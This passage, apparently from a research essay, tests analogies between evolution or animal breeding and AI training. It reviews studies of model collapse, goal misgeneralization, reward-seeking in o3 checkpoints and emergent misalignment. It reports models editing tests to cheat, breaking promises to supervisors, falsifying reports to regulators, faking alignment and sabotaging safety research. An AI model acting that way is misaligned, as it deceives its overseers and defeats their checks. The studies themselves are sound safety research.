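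The same calculation applies to a very simple model that learns from its own output. Suppose a computer measures the average and spread of M numbers, draws M new numbers from a bell curve with that average and spread, and repeats the process. The variance, a measure of spread, falls on average by a fraction 1/M each time. With 20 numbers, the loss is 5% per generation, the same as with 10 animals, which carry 20 copies of each gene. After 20 generations, only about 36% of the original variance remains on average. Rare items are the most likely to disappear. If a model writes 1,000 words at random, a word that makes up one in 1,000 words has a 37% chance of not appearing. If it doesn't appear, a new model trained only on this text cannot learn it.

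Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this on a language model with 125 million weights in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. When later generations were trained on none of the original articles, perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles, performance declined only slightly. In one example, the first text was about medieval church architecture, and by the ninth generation the output was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

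Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found a similar decline in image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. The title refers to mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle on the remains of other cattle. When they trained each generation only on the previous generation's pictures, quality and variety both fell. When they favoured the better-looking pictures, quality held up but variety fell faster, much as it does when breeders use only a few prize animals. Mixing in the same set of real photographs every time slowed the decline but did not stop it. Adding enough new real photographs in each generation prevented it.

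These experiments mostly discarded old data, which real developers have little reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when synthetic data is added to the real data and nothing is deleted. The difference shows up in a model that estimates a single number from a batch of noisy data and then generates a new batch around its estimate. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of random error, so after ten rounds the expected squared error is ten times what it was after one.

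If the batches pile up instead, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data. Its noise moves the estimate a tenth as far and adds only a hundredth as much squared error. The total after n rounds, relative to the first, is:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This is about 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65. After 100 rounds, only 1% of the data is real, yet the error has almost stopped growing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same limit for a standard method of fitting straight-line relationships. They then trained language models on children's stories, and other models to generate images and molecules. Test results got worse over the generations when synthetic data replaced the old data, but not when it was added to the old data.

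Later work has narrowed the disagreement without ending it. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2025), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues considered developers who keep all the data but can train on only a fixed amount of it. Models trained this way did worse than those trained on everything, but much better than those trained only on the newest data. More pessimistically, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) that if a constant share of the training data is synthetic and slightly wrong, adding more data eventually stops improving the model. Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues counted eight different definitions in the research. A model that stops improving has collapsed under some of them but not others, and it is a much smaller problem than a model whose output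 is unrelated to its prompt.

Sadowski's comparison came before these experiments, and its prediction held for a closed loop. The shared mechanism is genetic drift, in which repeated sampling removes variety. But a statistician could have predicted this without the comparison, and much of what makes inbreeding harmful has no counterpart in a network, because a network's weights do not come in pairs as an animal's genes do. Many harmful genes do damage only in an animal that inherits two copies, and related parents are more likely to both pass on the same one.

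The comparison with inbreeding misled people who took it to mean that decline was inevitable. Developers can train every new model on the original text if they keep it and can identify it, whereas a breeder cannot breed again from founding animals that have died unless someone froze their sperm or embryos.

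## Experiments on the goals that trained systems learn

The predictions from genetics concerned how simple, modular or varied a network's output would be. The evolution argument concerns a trained system's goals, which are harder to observe. It predicts that training produces inner optimizers, that they pursue proxy goals, and that the training criterion is not one of their goals. Researchers have looked for inner optimizers by working out what calculation a network performs, and for proxy goals by moving trained agents to settings where the proxy no longer matches the target. To test whether the training criterion is itself a goal, they have changed the information a model has about its grader.

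### Optimization inside a network

A language model can learn a task from its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if the prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with "house", the model will usually answer "maison". Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks whose layers use an operation called attention to combine information from different parts of the prompt.

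To find out how in-context learning works, researchers have trained small transformers on prompts that contain several inputs with their outputs, all following one linear rule, and then a new input whose output the transformer has to predict. The rule differs between prompts, so the transformer has to work it out from the examples. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, found strong evidence that transformers trained on such tasks do this by running gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

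Suppose the examples are 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and the new input is 3, so the right answer is 9. Gradient descent could start with a multiplier of 0, which predicts 0 for every input and makes the errors 3 and 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises the multiplier to 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, and the prediction for the new input becomes 4.5. A simple form of attention gets the same number without calculating a multiplier. It multiplies the new input by each example's input (3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6), weights the examples' outputs by the results (3 × 3 + 6 × 6 = 45), and scales the total by 0.1 to get 4.5. Another layer can take a second step, bringing the prediction to 6.75.

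Later papers disagree about which procedure the transformers learn. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) describes a version of gradient descent that adjusts its steps to the data. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they use a faster method instead of gradient descent, one that also accounts for how quickly the slope changes. In the example, the slope at the starting guess is −15 and changes by 5 for each unit of the multiplier, so dividing 15 by 5 gives the correct multiplier of 3 in one step.

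On any of these accounts, the network improves a guess by reducing a measure of error, which roughly meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an inner optimizer. They expected inner optimizers to arise in systems that face varied situations, and this network does, since every prompt has a new rule and ready-made answers would be useless. Their reasoning did not depend on biology, so the analogy with evolution contributed little to the prediction.

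Running this procedure is much less than having a goal. The procedure fits a rule to a few numbers in the prompt, then starts again with different numbers in the next prompt. Its objective covers nothing outside the prompt. A person who works out a square root by successive guesses is also running an optimization procedure, and studying it wouldn't reveal that person's ambitions. The inner objective also closely matches the outer one the researchers trained for, since both reward accurate predictions, whereas the evolution argument is about inner objectives that differ from the outer one.

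These experiments show that training can build a procedure that needs repeated steps into a transformer, at least when a few steps are enough. This answers one doubt about inner optimizers, which arose because information passes through a transformer's layers only once for each token it produces, with no loop. But the evidence comes from small networks doing regression, and it doesn't show that a frontier model has a lasting objective that it searches for ways to achieve.

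### The agent that ran to the right

A system can follow a proxy goal without containing an optimizer, so researchers can test for proxy goals by watching what the system does. The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. In every level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

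The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. An agent that fell into pits would have shown an ordinary failure of skill.

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. The trained agent touched the visible coin slightly more often than that, so it may not have been completely indifferent to it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with ten separately trained agents, which earned almost the same reward whether or not they could see the coin. In another repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent did only 3.63% better than a baseline,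 and that improvement may have come just from learning to avoid monsters and lava.

A small change in training largely removed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in testing. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere.

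Similar failures appeared in other games. Langosco and colleagues ran the first three experiments in the table, and Shah and colleagues ran the last.

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the top right corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem (89% of the time) |
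| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
| Reward for apples, in games so short that monsters were almost always present | Longer games, in which the agent often destroyed all the monsters | Kept collecting shields that it no longer needed |

The keys and shields are the closest parallels to human evolution. Like food for an animal, they were useful only as a means to something else, and the agent kept collecting them after they stopped being useful. In the shield game, the agent's own success created the new conditions, much as human technology did. Agents trained on games four times as long experienced periods without monsters and collected apples during them, as intended.

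These count as forecasts, because alignment researchers had proposed both the cheese maze and the keys and chests before Langosco and colleagues built them. The explanation in *AGI Ruin*, that training cannot correct a wrong goal that earns a perfect score, also held up. Once a few levels penalized running past the coin, gradient descent had an error to correct. But the same explanation covers Hanada's network that learns to recognize dogs by the snow around them. Shah and colleagues also list several real image classifiers with faults of this kind, such as one that judged whether a skin lesion was cancerous partly by whether the photograph included a ruler. Someone who knew about those classifiers could have predicted the CoinRun result without thinking about evolution.

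The evolution argument was also little help in predicting which proxy an agent would learn. The CoinRun agent had two parts, one that chose its moves and another that estimated how much reward it would get. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no clear difference to them. To test whether the agent was also trying to reach the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached it, the agent ran straight through and kept going right, which showed that the two parts had learned different proxies from the same rewards.

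The quick fix supports the breeding comparison, but developers still have to guess which proxy to rule out, and they can't easily tell how much variation is enough. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer reliably in the corner.

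Language models make similar mistakes. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model trained on questions whose right answer was always option A learned to favour that position. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten examples of working out sums such as j + o − 6, in which it had to ask for two unknown values first. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", although its instructions were to answer once it knew all the values. Gopher could do the sum, but it had learned from the examples to ask a question first.

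### Predicting which proxy an agent will learn

According to the childhood argument, a system's values should resemble what earned it reward, so developers should be able to foresee them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used small mazes to test how far this is possible. They trained 298 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some with one training goal and some with two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first.

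The agents had consistent preferences between these objects, although nothing in training required them to. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a score and modelled the agent's chance of choosing one object over another as a function of the difference between their scores. Scores calculated from three-quarters of the pairings correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest.

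Brown and Young also predicted preferences from an agent's training alone. In their model, the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features, and training on an object raises those values until the agent reliably goes to it. Features that the network learns more easily gain a larger share of the value. Suppose training gives a red cross a value of 4, and the network learns crosses three times as easily as red. The cross shape is then worth 3 and the colour 1. Given a blue cross and a red ring, the agent should prefer the blue cross by 2 points, so when it reaches one of them, it should choose the blue cross about 88% of the time.

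The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It has 57 adjustable numbers, which are the same for all the agents, while each agent has about 4.8 million weights. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training goal, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two.

This supports the childhood argument in a very simple setting, but the researchers had to measure how similar agents behaved before they could make good predictions. Shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent was influenced more by colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. A developer who knew only what each agent had earned reward for could not have foreseen this difference.

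### Whether reward becomes the goal

The agents in these games ignored the thing that earned them reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued against expecting agents to come to want the reward itself. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

Turner argues that training strengthens the calculations a system is using when it is rewarded. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training then strengthens the calculations the robot used to recognize the rubbish and steer towards the bin. The robot may later discover that the button controls its training, but training has never strengthened a desire for the button. The robot also has a reason not to press it, because doing so would make the robot more inclined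 to press buttons and less inclined to tidy up.

Turner argues that selecting agents that earn a lot of reward need not favour agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If the only red object in a maze is the goal, an agent that wants red objects will do as well as one that wants reward. Turner also points out that evolution selected for fitness without producing creatures that try to maximize it. *AGI Ruin* uses the same fact to warn that developers will not get the goal they train for, but here it is reassuring, because few developers would want a model that cared only about its score.

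Turner's argument has an exception that matters a great deal for language models. If an agent already acts because it expects reward, training will strengthen that way of deciding along with everything else that led to success. Turner thought early agents would have no reason to think about reward, but acknowledged not having analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Pretraining exposes such a model to text about reward, graders and AI training before reinforcement learning begins.

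A model that cheats by deleting a failing test may have learned to pursue reward, or it may just have learned a habit of deleting failing tests. To tell which, researchers have to change what the grader rewards and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind developed at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers found that models often recognised they were being tested when the prompt stated the grader's preference, which is the simplest method. One model chose what users wanted because it thought a grader would reward that choice.

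The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, written as though the grader had a particular preference. The documents described only what the grader and others wanted, and gave no examples of AI systems acting on those wishes that a model might have imitated.

Marks and colleagues had used a related method in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model documents about flaws in reward models and trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model then exploited others it had not been trained on. A model that had learned only separate habits would probably have exploited only the flaws it was trained on, so this one seems to have learned something more like "do what the reward model scores highly". However, the researchers set out to produce such a model, so their result does not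 show that ordinary reinforcement learning would.

Højmark and colleagues first tried changing beliefs about the grader alone, but this had a serious problem. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may assume that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite sets of documents. For one copy, the grader preferred a compact way of building lists in Python and users preferred a longer one. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The measure of reward-seeking was:

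gap = (share of compact code when the grader prefers it) − (share of compact code when users prefer it)

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, one that follows users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero. To compare results across tests, the researchers converted the shares to log-odds, because a share near 100% has little room to rise. On that scale, a rise from 95% to 98% is about as large as one from 50% to 73%.

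To check the method, they fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trying to please. The copy trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points when the documents set the grader against users. The method worked less well on the copy trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training and to the fact that the original model already favoured the grader.

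They then tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities, and the checkpoints had no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other, they said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

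| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded finishing. Most of the gap therefore appeared because the model kept its promise much more often after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. In a second test, where the model could succeed by falsifying a report to regulators, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

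A later checkpoint might simply learn better from documents. To check this, the researchers looked at coding style in four checkpoints and also set users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against one another. Averaged over 14 tests, the model's choices increasingly favored the grader over each of the others, while its choices among the others changed much less. Better learning from documents should have widened all the gaps. However, only two of the four main coding tests showed a clear rise, and the other two gave mixed results.

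The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests that checked their work. In gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points with this training. In Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had probably learned more than this one way of cheating.

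### What the gap shows about motives

The late o3 checkpoint behaved differently depending on what it read about the grader, whereas a model with the equivalent of a squirrel's urge to hide nuts would have behaved much the same regardless. The prediction that a model's motives would not include the training criterion therefore failed in this case. Comparing training to childhood would have led to the same wrong prediction.

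Turner's claim was narrower, and the results count against it less clearly. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, whatever the reason. The gap therefore cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from a deceptively aligned one. Still, when the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise, even though this left the task unfinished and the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted it finished. This is close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which is a model that prefers reward to a completed task.

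The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and they don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released. In a discussion of *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, commenters noted that the released model scored lower than the checkpoints and suggested that later safety training caused the drop. It is unclear whether that training removed the tendency or only hid it.

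Other evidence from the same run supports this conclusion but is harder to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models reasoned more about how they were being graded or overseen as reinforcement learning continued. A critical reply, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, quotes their statement that successful reward hacking stayed very rare over the same period. A model can therefore think about a grader without cheating it, and could do so just to work out what a vague task requires. The experiment with two copies is stronger evidence because it changes the model's belief and measures what the model then does.

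This method works only if the documents produce beliefs that affect behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used such documents to convince a model that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model held to this belief under hostile questioning and in debates, but it still began to misbehave more widely when it learned to hack. An instruction with the same message in the training prompts largely prevented this wider misbehaviour. A model can therefore defend a belief well even when the belief does not have the expected effect on its training.

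This mainly makes small gaps hard to interpret. If the documents had little effect on the copies' beliefs, the two copies would behave alike and the researchers would underestimate reward-seeking. Weak beliefs could not easily explain a 78-point difference between copies of the same model. But as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, a developer who found no gap in a new model could not safely conclude that it was indifferent to its grader.

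### Whether it matters that the model already knows about graders

Pope argued that humans do not pursue fitness because their ancestors had no concept of it, whereas a language model already knows what graders are when reinforcement learning begins. If this difference explains why the late o3 checkpoint followed its grader, someone could have identified in advance why the human case would be misleading.

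The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. The CoinRun agent started without any knowledge of rewards or graders, and it learned to run to the right. The o3 checkpoints had already been trained on text about both, and they became sensitive to what the grader would reward. But a small game-playing network differs from o3 in many other ways, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

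Comparisons between language models are more useful, and they show that having the concept of a grader is not enough to produce a large gap. The early o3 checkpoint had the same pretraining as the late one, but its gap was only 16 points. Kimi K2.5's pretraining data surely included text about graders too, and its gap was 2 points before it learned to cheat. Further reinforcement learning increased the gap in both cases. We would expect this from Turner's exception, in which pretraining makes thoughts about the grader possible and reinforcement learning strengthens them when they help the model score well.

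It may also explain why people who learn about evolution don't start trying to have as many descendants as possible. They learn the concept after most of their desires have formed, and natural selection has had very little time to favour people who act on it.

A model taught a good rule can still learn to break it if later training rewards breaking it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, on a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. Models trained on the rules learned to cheat, as did a model that wasn't, whose rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The childhood argument predicts that a model adopts a goal more readily if it already has the concept, but this prediction concerns rewards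 that fit both the intended goal and a proxy. The rewards in this experiment directly opposed the intended goal, so the result doesn't refute the prediction.

A direct test would compare two language models that differed only in their pretraining text. Researchers would remove all discussion of graders, rewards and AI training from one model's text, give both models the same reinforcement learning, and then fine-tune copies of each on documents about what the grader rewards. The filtered model would first read about graders after reinforcement learning had ended, too late for that training to have strengthened any thoughts about them. If Pope's explanation is right, the filtered model should show little or no gap. If it followed the grader as closely as the other model did, prior knowledge of graders could not explain the difference between language models and early humans.

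## Experiments on selecting for one trait and changing others

Training can change behaviour that nobody rewarded or even checked. Similarly, a farmer who keeps breeding from the heaviest hens may end up with hens that lay fewer eggs. Geneticists have a rule for estimating such correlated responses in advance, and gradient descent follows a very similar one. Breeding is therefore a natural place to look for predictions about the side effects of training.

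### The breeder's equation

The average change in a single trait over one generation is its heritability multiplied by the selection differential. Heritability is the share of the variation between animals that comes from genetic differences they can pass on. The selection differential is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the flock's average. If the heritability of weight is 0.4 and the chosen parents average 500 grams heavier than the flock, the next generation will average about 200 grams heavier than the last.

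*Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* gives the version for several traits at once:

change in traits = G × β

The selection gradient, β, has one number for each trait, which is how steeply an animal's relative number of offspring rises with that trait. The genetic covariance matrix, G, is a square table with each trait's genetic variance on the diagonal. The other entries are covariances, which measure how much genetic differences in two traits go together.

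Suppose that weight, in hundreds of grams, has a genetic variance of 4, that eggs per year have a genetic variance of 9, and that the covariance is −3. The farmer selects only for weight, so the gradient is 0.5 for weight and 0 for eggs:

change in weight = 4 × 0.5 + (−3) × 0 = 2

change in eggs = (−3) × 0.5 + 9 × 0 = −1.5

The hens gain 200 grams and lay 1.5 fewer eggs a year, although the farmer did not select for egg-laying. The farmer could prevent the loss by also favouring good layers, with a selection gradient of 1/6 for eggs, but the hens would then gain only 150 grams.

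Covariance arises when one gene affects both traits, or when genes for the two traits lie close together on a chromosome and offspring usually inherit them together. Before selecting anything, breeders can estimate it from how closely relatives resemble one another. These predictions are useful but fallible. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* describes a successful prediction in *Brassica rapa*, the species that includes turnips. In *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics*, by contrast, selecting some lines for large bodies and others for small ones changed body size in only one direction.

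### The same rule for a network

When a network takes a small training step on task A, its loss on task B changes by approximately:

change in B's loss = −learning rate × overlap

Multiplying each weight's slope for task A by its slope for task B and adding up the results gives the overlap. For example, a network might have two weights, with slopes of 3 and 4 for task A, and a learning rate of 0.01.

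| Slopes for task B | Overlap with A | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and −1 | 12 − 4 = 8 | −0.08 (B improves) |
| 4 and −3 | 12 − 12 = 0 | about 0 |
| −4 and 1 | −12 + 4 = −8 | +0.08 (B gets worse) |

Suppose training rewards several behaviours by different amounts, where each behaviour is a number that depends on the weights, such as the probability of a polite answer. After one small step, the change in the behaviours is the learning rate times the table of their overlaps times the list of rewards. This has the same form as the breeder's equation, with the rewards in place of β and the overlaps in place of G.

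However, genetic covariance (G) describes inherited differences between animals, whereas the overlaps exist inside a single model. They depend on which weights its behaviours share, which is largely a result of the text it learned from. Both tables change as selection or training continues, so a calculation made at the start becomes less reliable.

### From insecure code to general malice

The best-known side effect of fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task produces broadly bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recall in *Conditional misalignment* that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations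 unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to test questions were misaligned, and the share rose to 65% when the questions resembled programming tasks.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the researchers trained on secure code, or on the same kind of insecure code requested by the user for teaching. The flaws alone therefore did not cause the effect, and the model seems to have learned something about the intentions behind the code.

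*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect well beyond programming. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

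Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. This too caused broad misalignment. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so the model could not simply have copied a malicious style from its training examples. They suggest that pretraining had already given the model a general representation of bad behaviour that was easy to strengthen.

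Harmless training data can also cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on unpopular tastes in art, music and books, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. Fine-tuning on popular tastes did not have this effect.

### From cheating to sabotage

Those researchers all chose the bad behaviour deliberately, but developers are more likely to train it by accident, when they reward a model that has cheated. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning on programming tasks whose graders could be fooled. According to *Shallow Beliefs*, the models that learned to cheat also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

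Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* with an open model, Llama 3.3. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and gave the model hints on how to cheat, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They then measured its behaviour in other settings. In one, the model worked for a trading firm and could expand its role by framing a colleague for breaking the law. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in the runs where it never learned to.

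The size of the effect varies. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real programming tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Developers therefore have good reason to check a model's honesty after they find that it has been cheating.

### Warmth and accuracy

Training a model to have a trait that developers want can also have side effects. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations more warmly while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions with known answers. The table gives the results from their later paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

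| Test | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 points |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', and the gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The warm models were also more sycophantic, meaning they agreed more often with users who were wrong. When users included a false belief in a question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher.

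Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', so fine-tuning in general did not cause the warm models' additional errors. The warm models had not become less able in general, either. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except for the smallest model's score on one test, and they refused harmful requests about as often as before.

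Ibrahim and colleagues used research on human conversation to predict which trait would suffer. People who want to seem warm often soften the truth or avoid contradicting someone. If warmth and accommodation go together in the text that a model learns from, training for one should increase the other. This prediction relies on traits that vary together, but they do so in human writing, and knowledge of hens or foxes would not have suggested it.

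### Predicting which traits will change

The analogy with selective breeding predicts that training for one trait will change others, and this prediction held. The explanation behind it is also roughly right, since shared weights can link two behaviours much as shared genes can link two traits. But the analogy adds little, because the same prediction follows from the overlap between the two behaviours' gradients.

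Animal breeding doesn't help predict which other traits will change when a model is trained for one. The covariance between weight and egg production in hens comes from their genes, so it can't be used to predict whether training a model to write insecure code will also make it express admiration for Nazis. Even the floppy ears of the farm foxes turned out to be weak evidence that selecting for tameness changes unrelated traits.

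Nobody appears to have forecast emergent misalignment from biology. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) says that Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident. A defence of the breeding comparison written after the discovery, *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, treats emergent misalignment as a possible quirk of how gradient descent updates a network. Its author could have called it a correlated response, but instead remarked that people don't usually change their whole personality because of a few recent rewards.

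The breeders' method is more useful here than their results with animals, because researchers can also measure how a model's behaviours are related before training it. Li and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on 822 test prompts and calculated how far the activity for each prompt was from the average for the planned training data. They then fine-tuned the model on bad data and scored its answers. Prompts closer to the training data drew more malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance grew. These correlations are for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the network layer where the relationship was strongest, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

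Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) measured the overlaps directly in *Follow the Gradient*. They compared 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code with the harmful answers that misaligned models had given to unrelated questions. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one overlapped more with the harmful answers 60% of the time in a Qwen model and 87% of the time in a Mistral model, compared with 50% by chance. The models were already misaligned when measured, so the result supports the explanation but does not show that overlaps could have predicted the misalignment.

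The method still has a practical use. Reddy and colleagues ranked the 939,343 examples in a public fine-tuning dataset by their overlap with unsafe answers and removed the top 20%. Models trained on the rest were harder to trick into harmful answers, and the success rate of one kind of attack fell by up to 22%. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories, which few people would have suspected.

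Researchers still disagree about what links the narrow task to the broad behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. In an interview summarized by Qureshi, Owain Evans, one of the discoverers of emergent misalignment, favours a similar explanation, that fine-tuning sometimes changes the model's conception of the character it is playing.

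Li and colleagues object that no single direction in a model's activity accounts for every case. The directions they extracted from models trained on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but the medical direction was almost unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Converting the training data from advice to code, or the reverse, without changing its content reduced the effect by about half on average.

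*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows that knowing which behaviours are linked does not necessarily allow a developer to separate them. When the researchers prevented certain weights from changing along a set of persona directions, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Removing the same directions from the model's internal activity throughout training prevented the misalignment, but the model failed to learn the narrow task.

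### Inoculation prompting

One way to separate a wanted trait from an unwanted one is to ask for the unwanted one during training, which Tan and colleagues call inoculation prompting. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters, and put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. When they later removed the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. A model trained without the instruction learned both habits.

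The probable explanation is that training changes a model less when the examples are less surprising. In a language model, training pushes up the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99, but if the instruction has already raised the probability to 90%, the push is only 0.1. Training with the instruction should therefore do less to make the model speak Spanish everywhere.

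Tan and colleagues trained models with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes, and the models still learned the narrow task. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention any flaw in the code did not reduce the misalignment. In another test, they taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals. The instruction "You are Alice" inoculated the model against writing in capitals only after it had learned this association.

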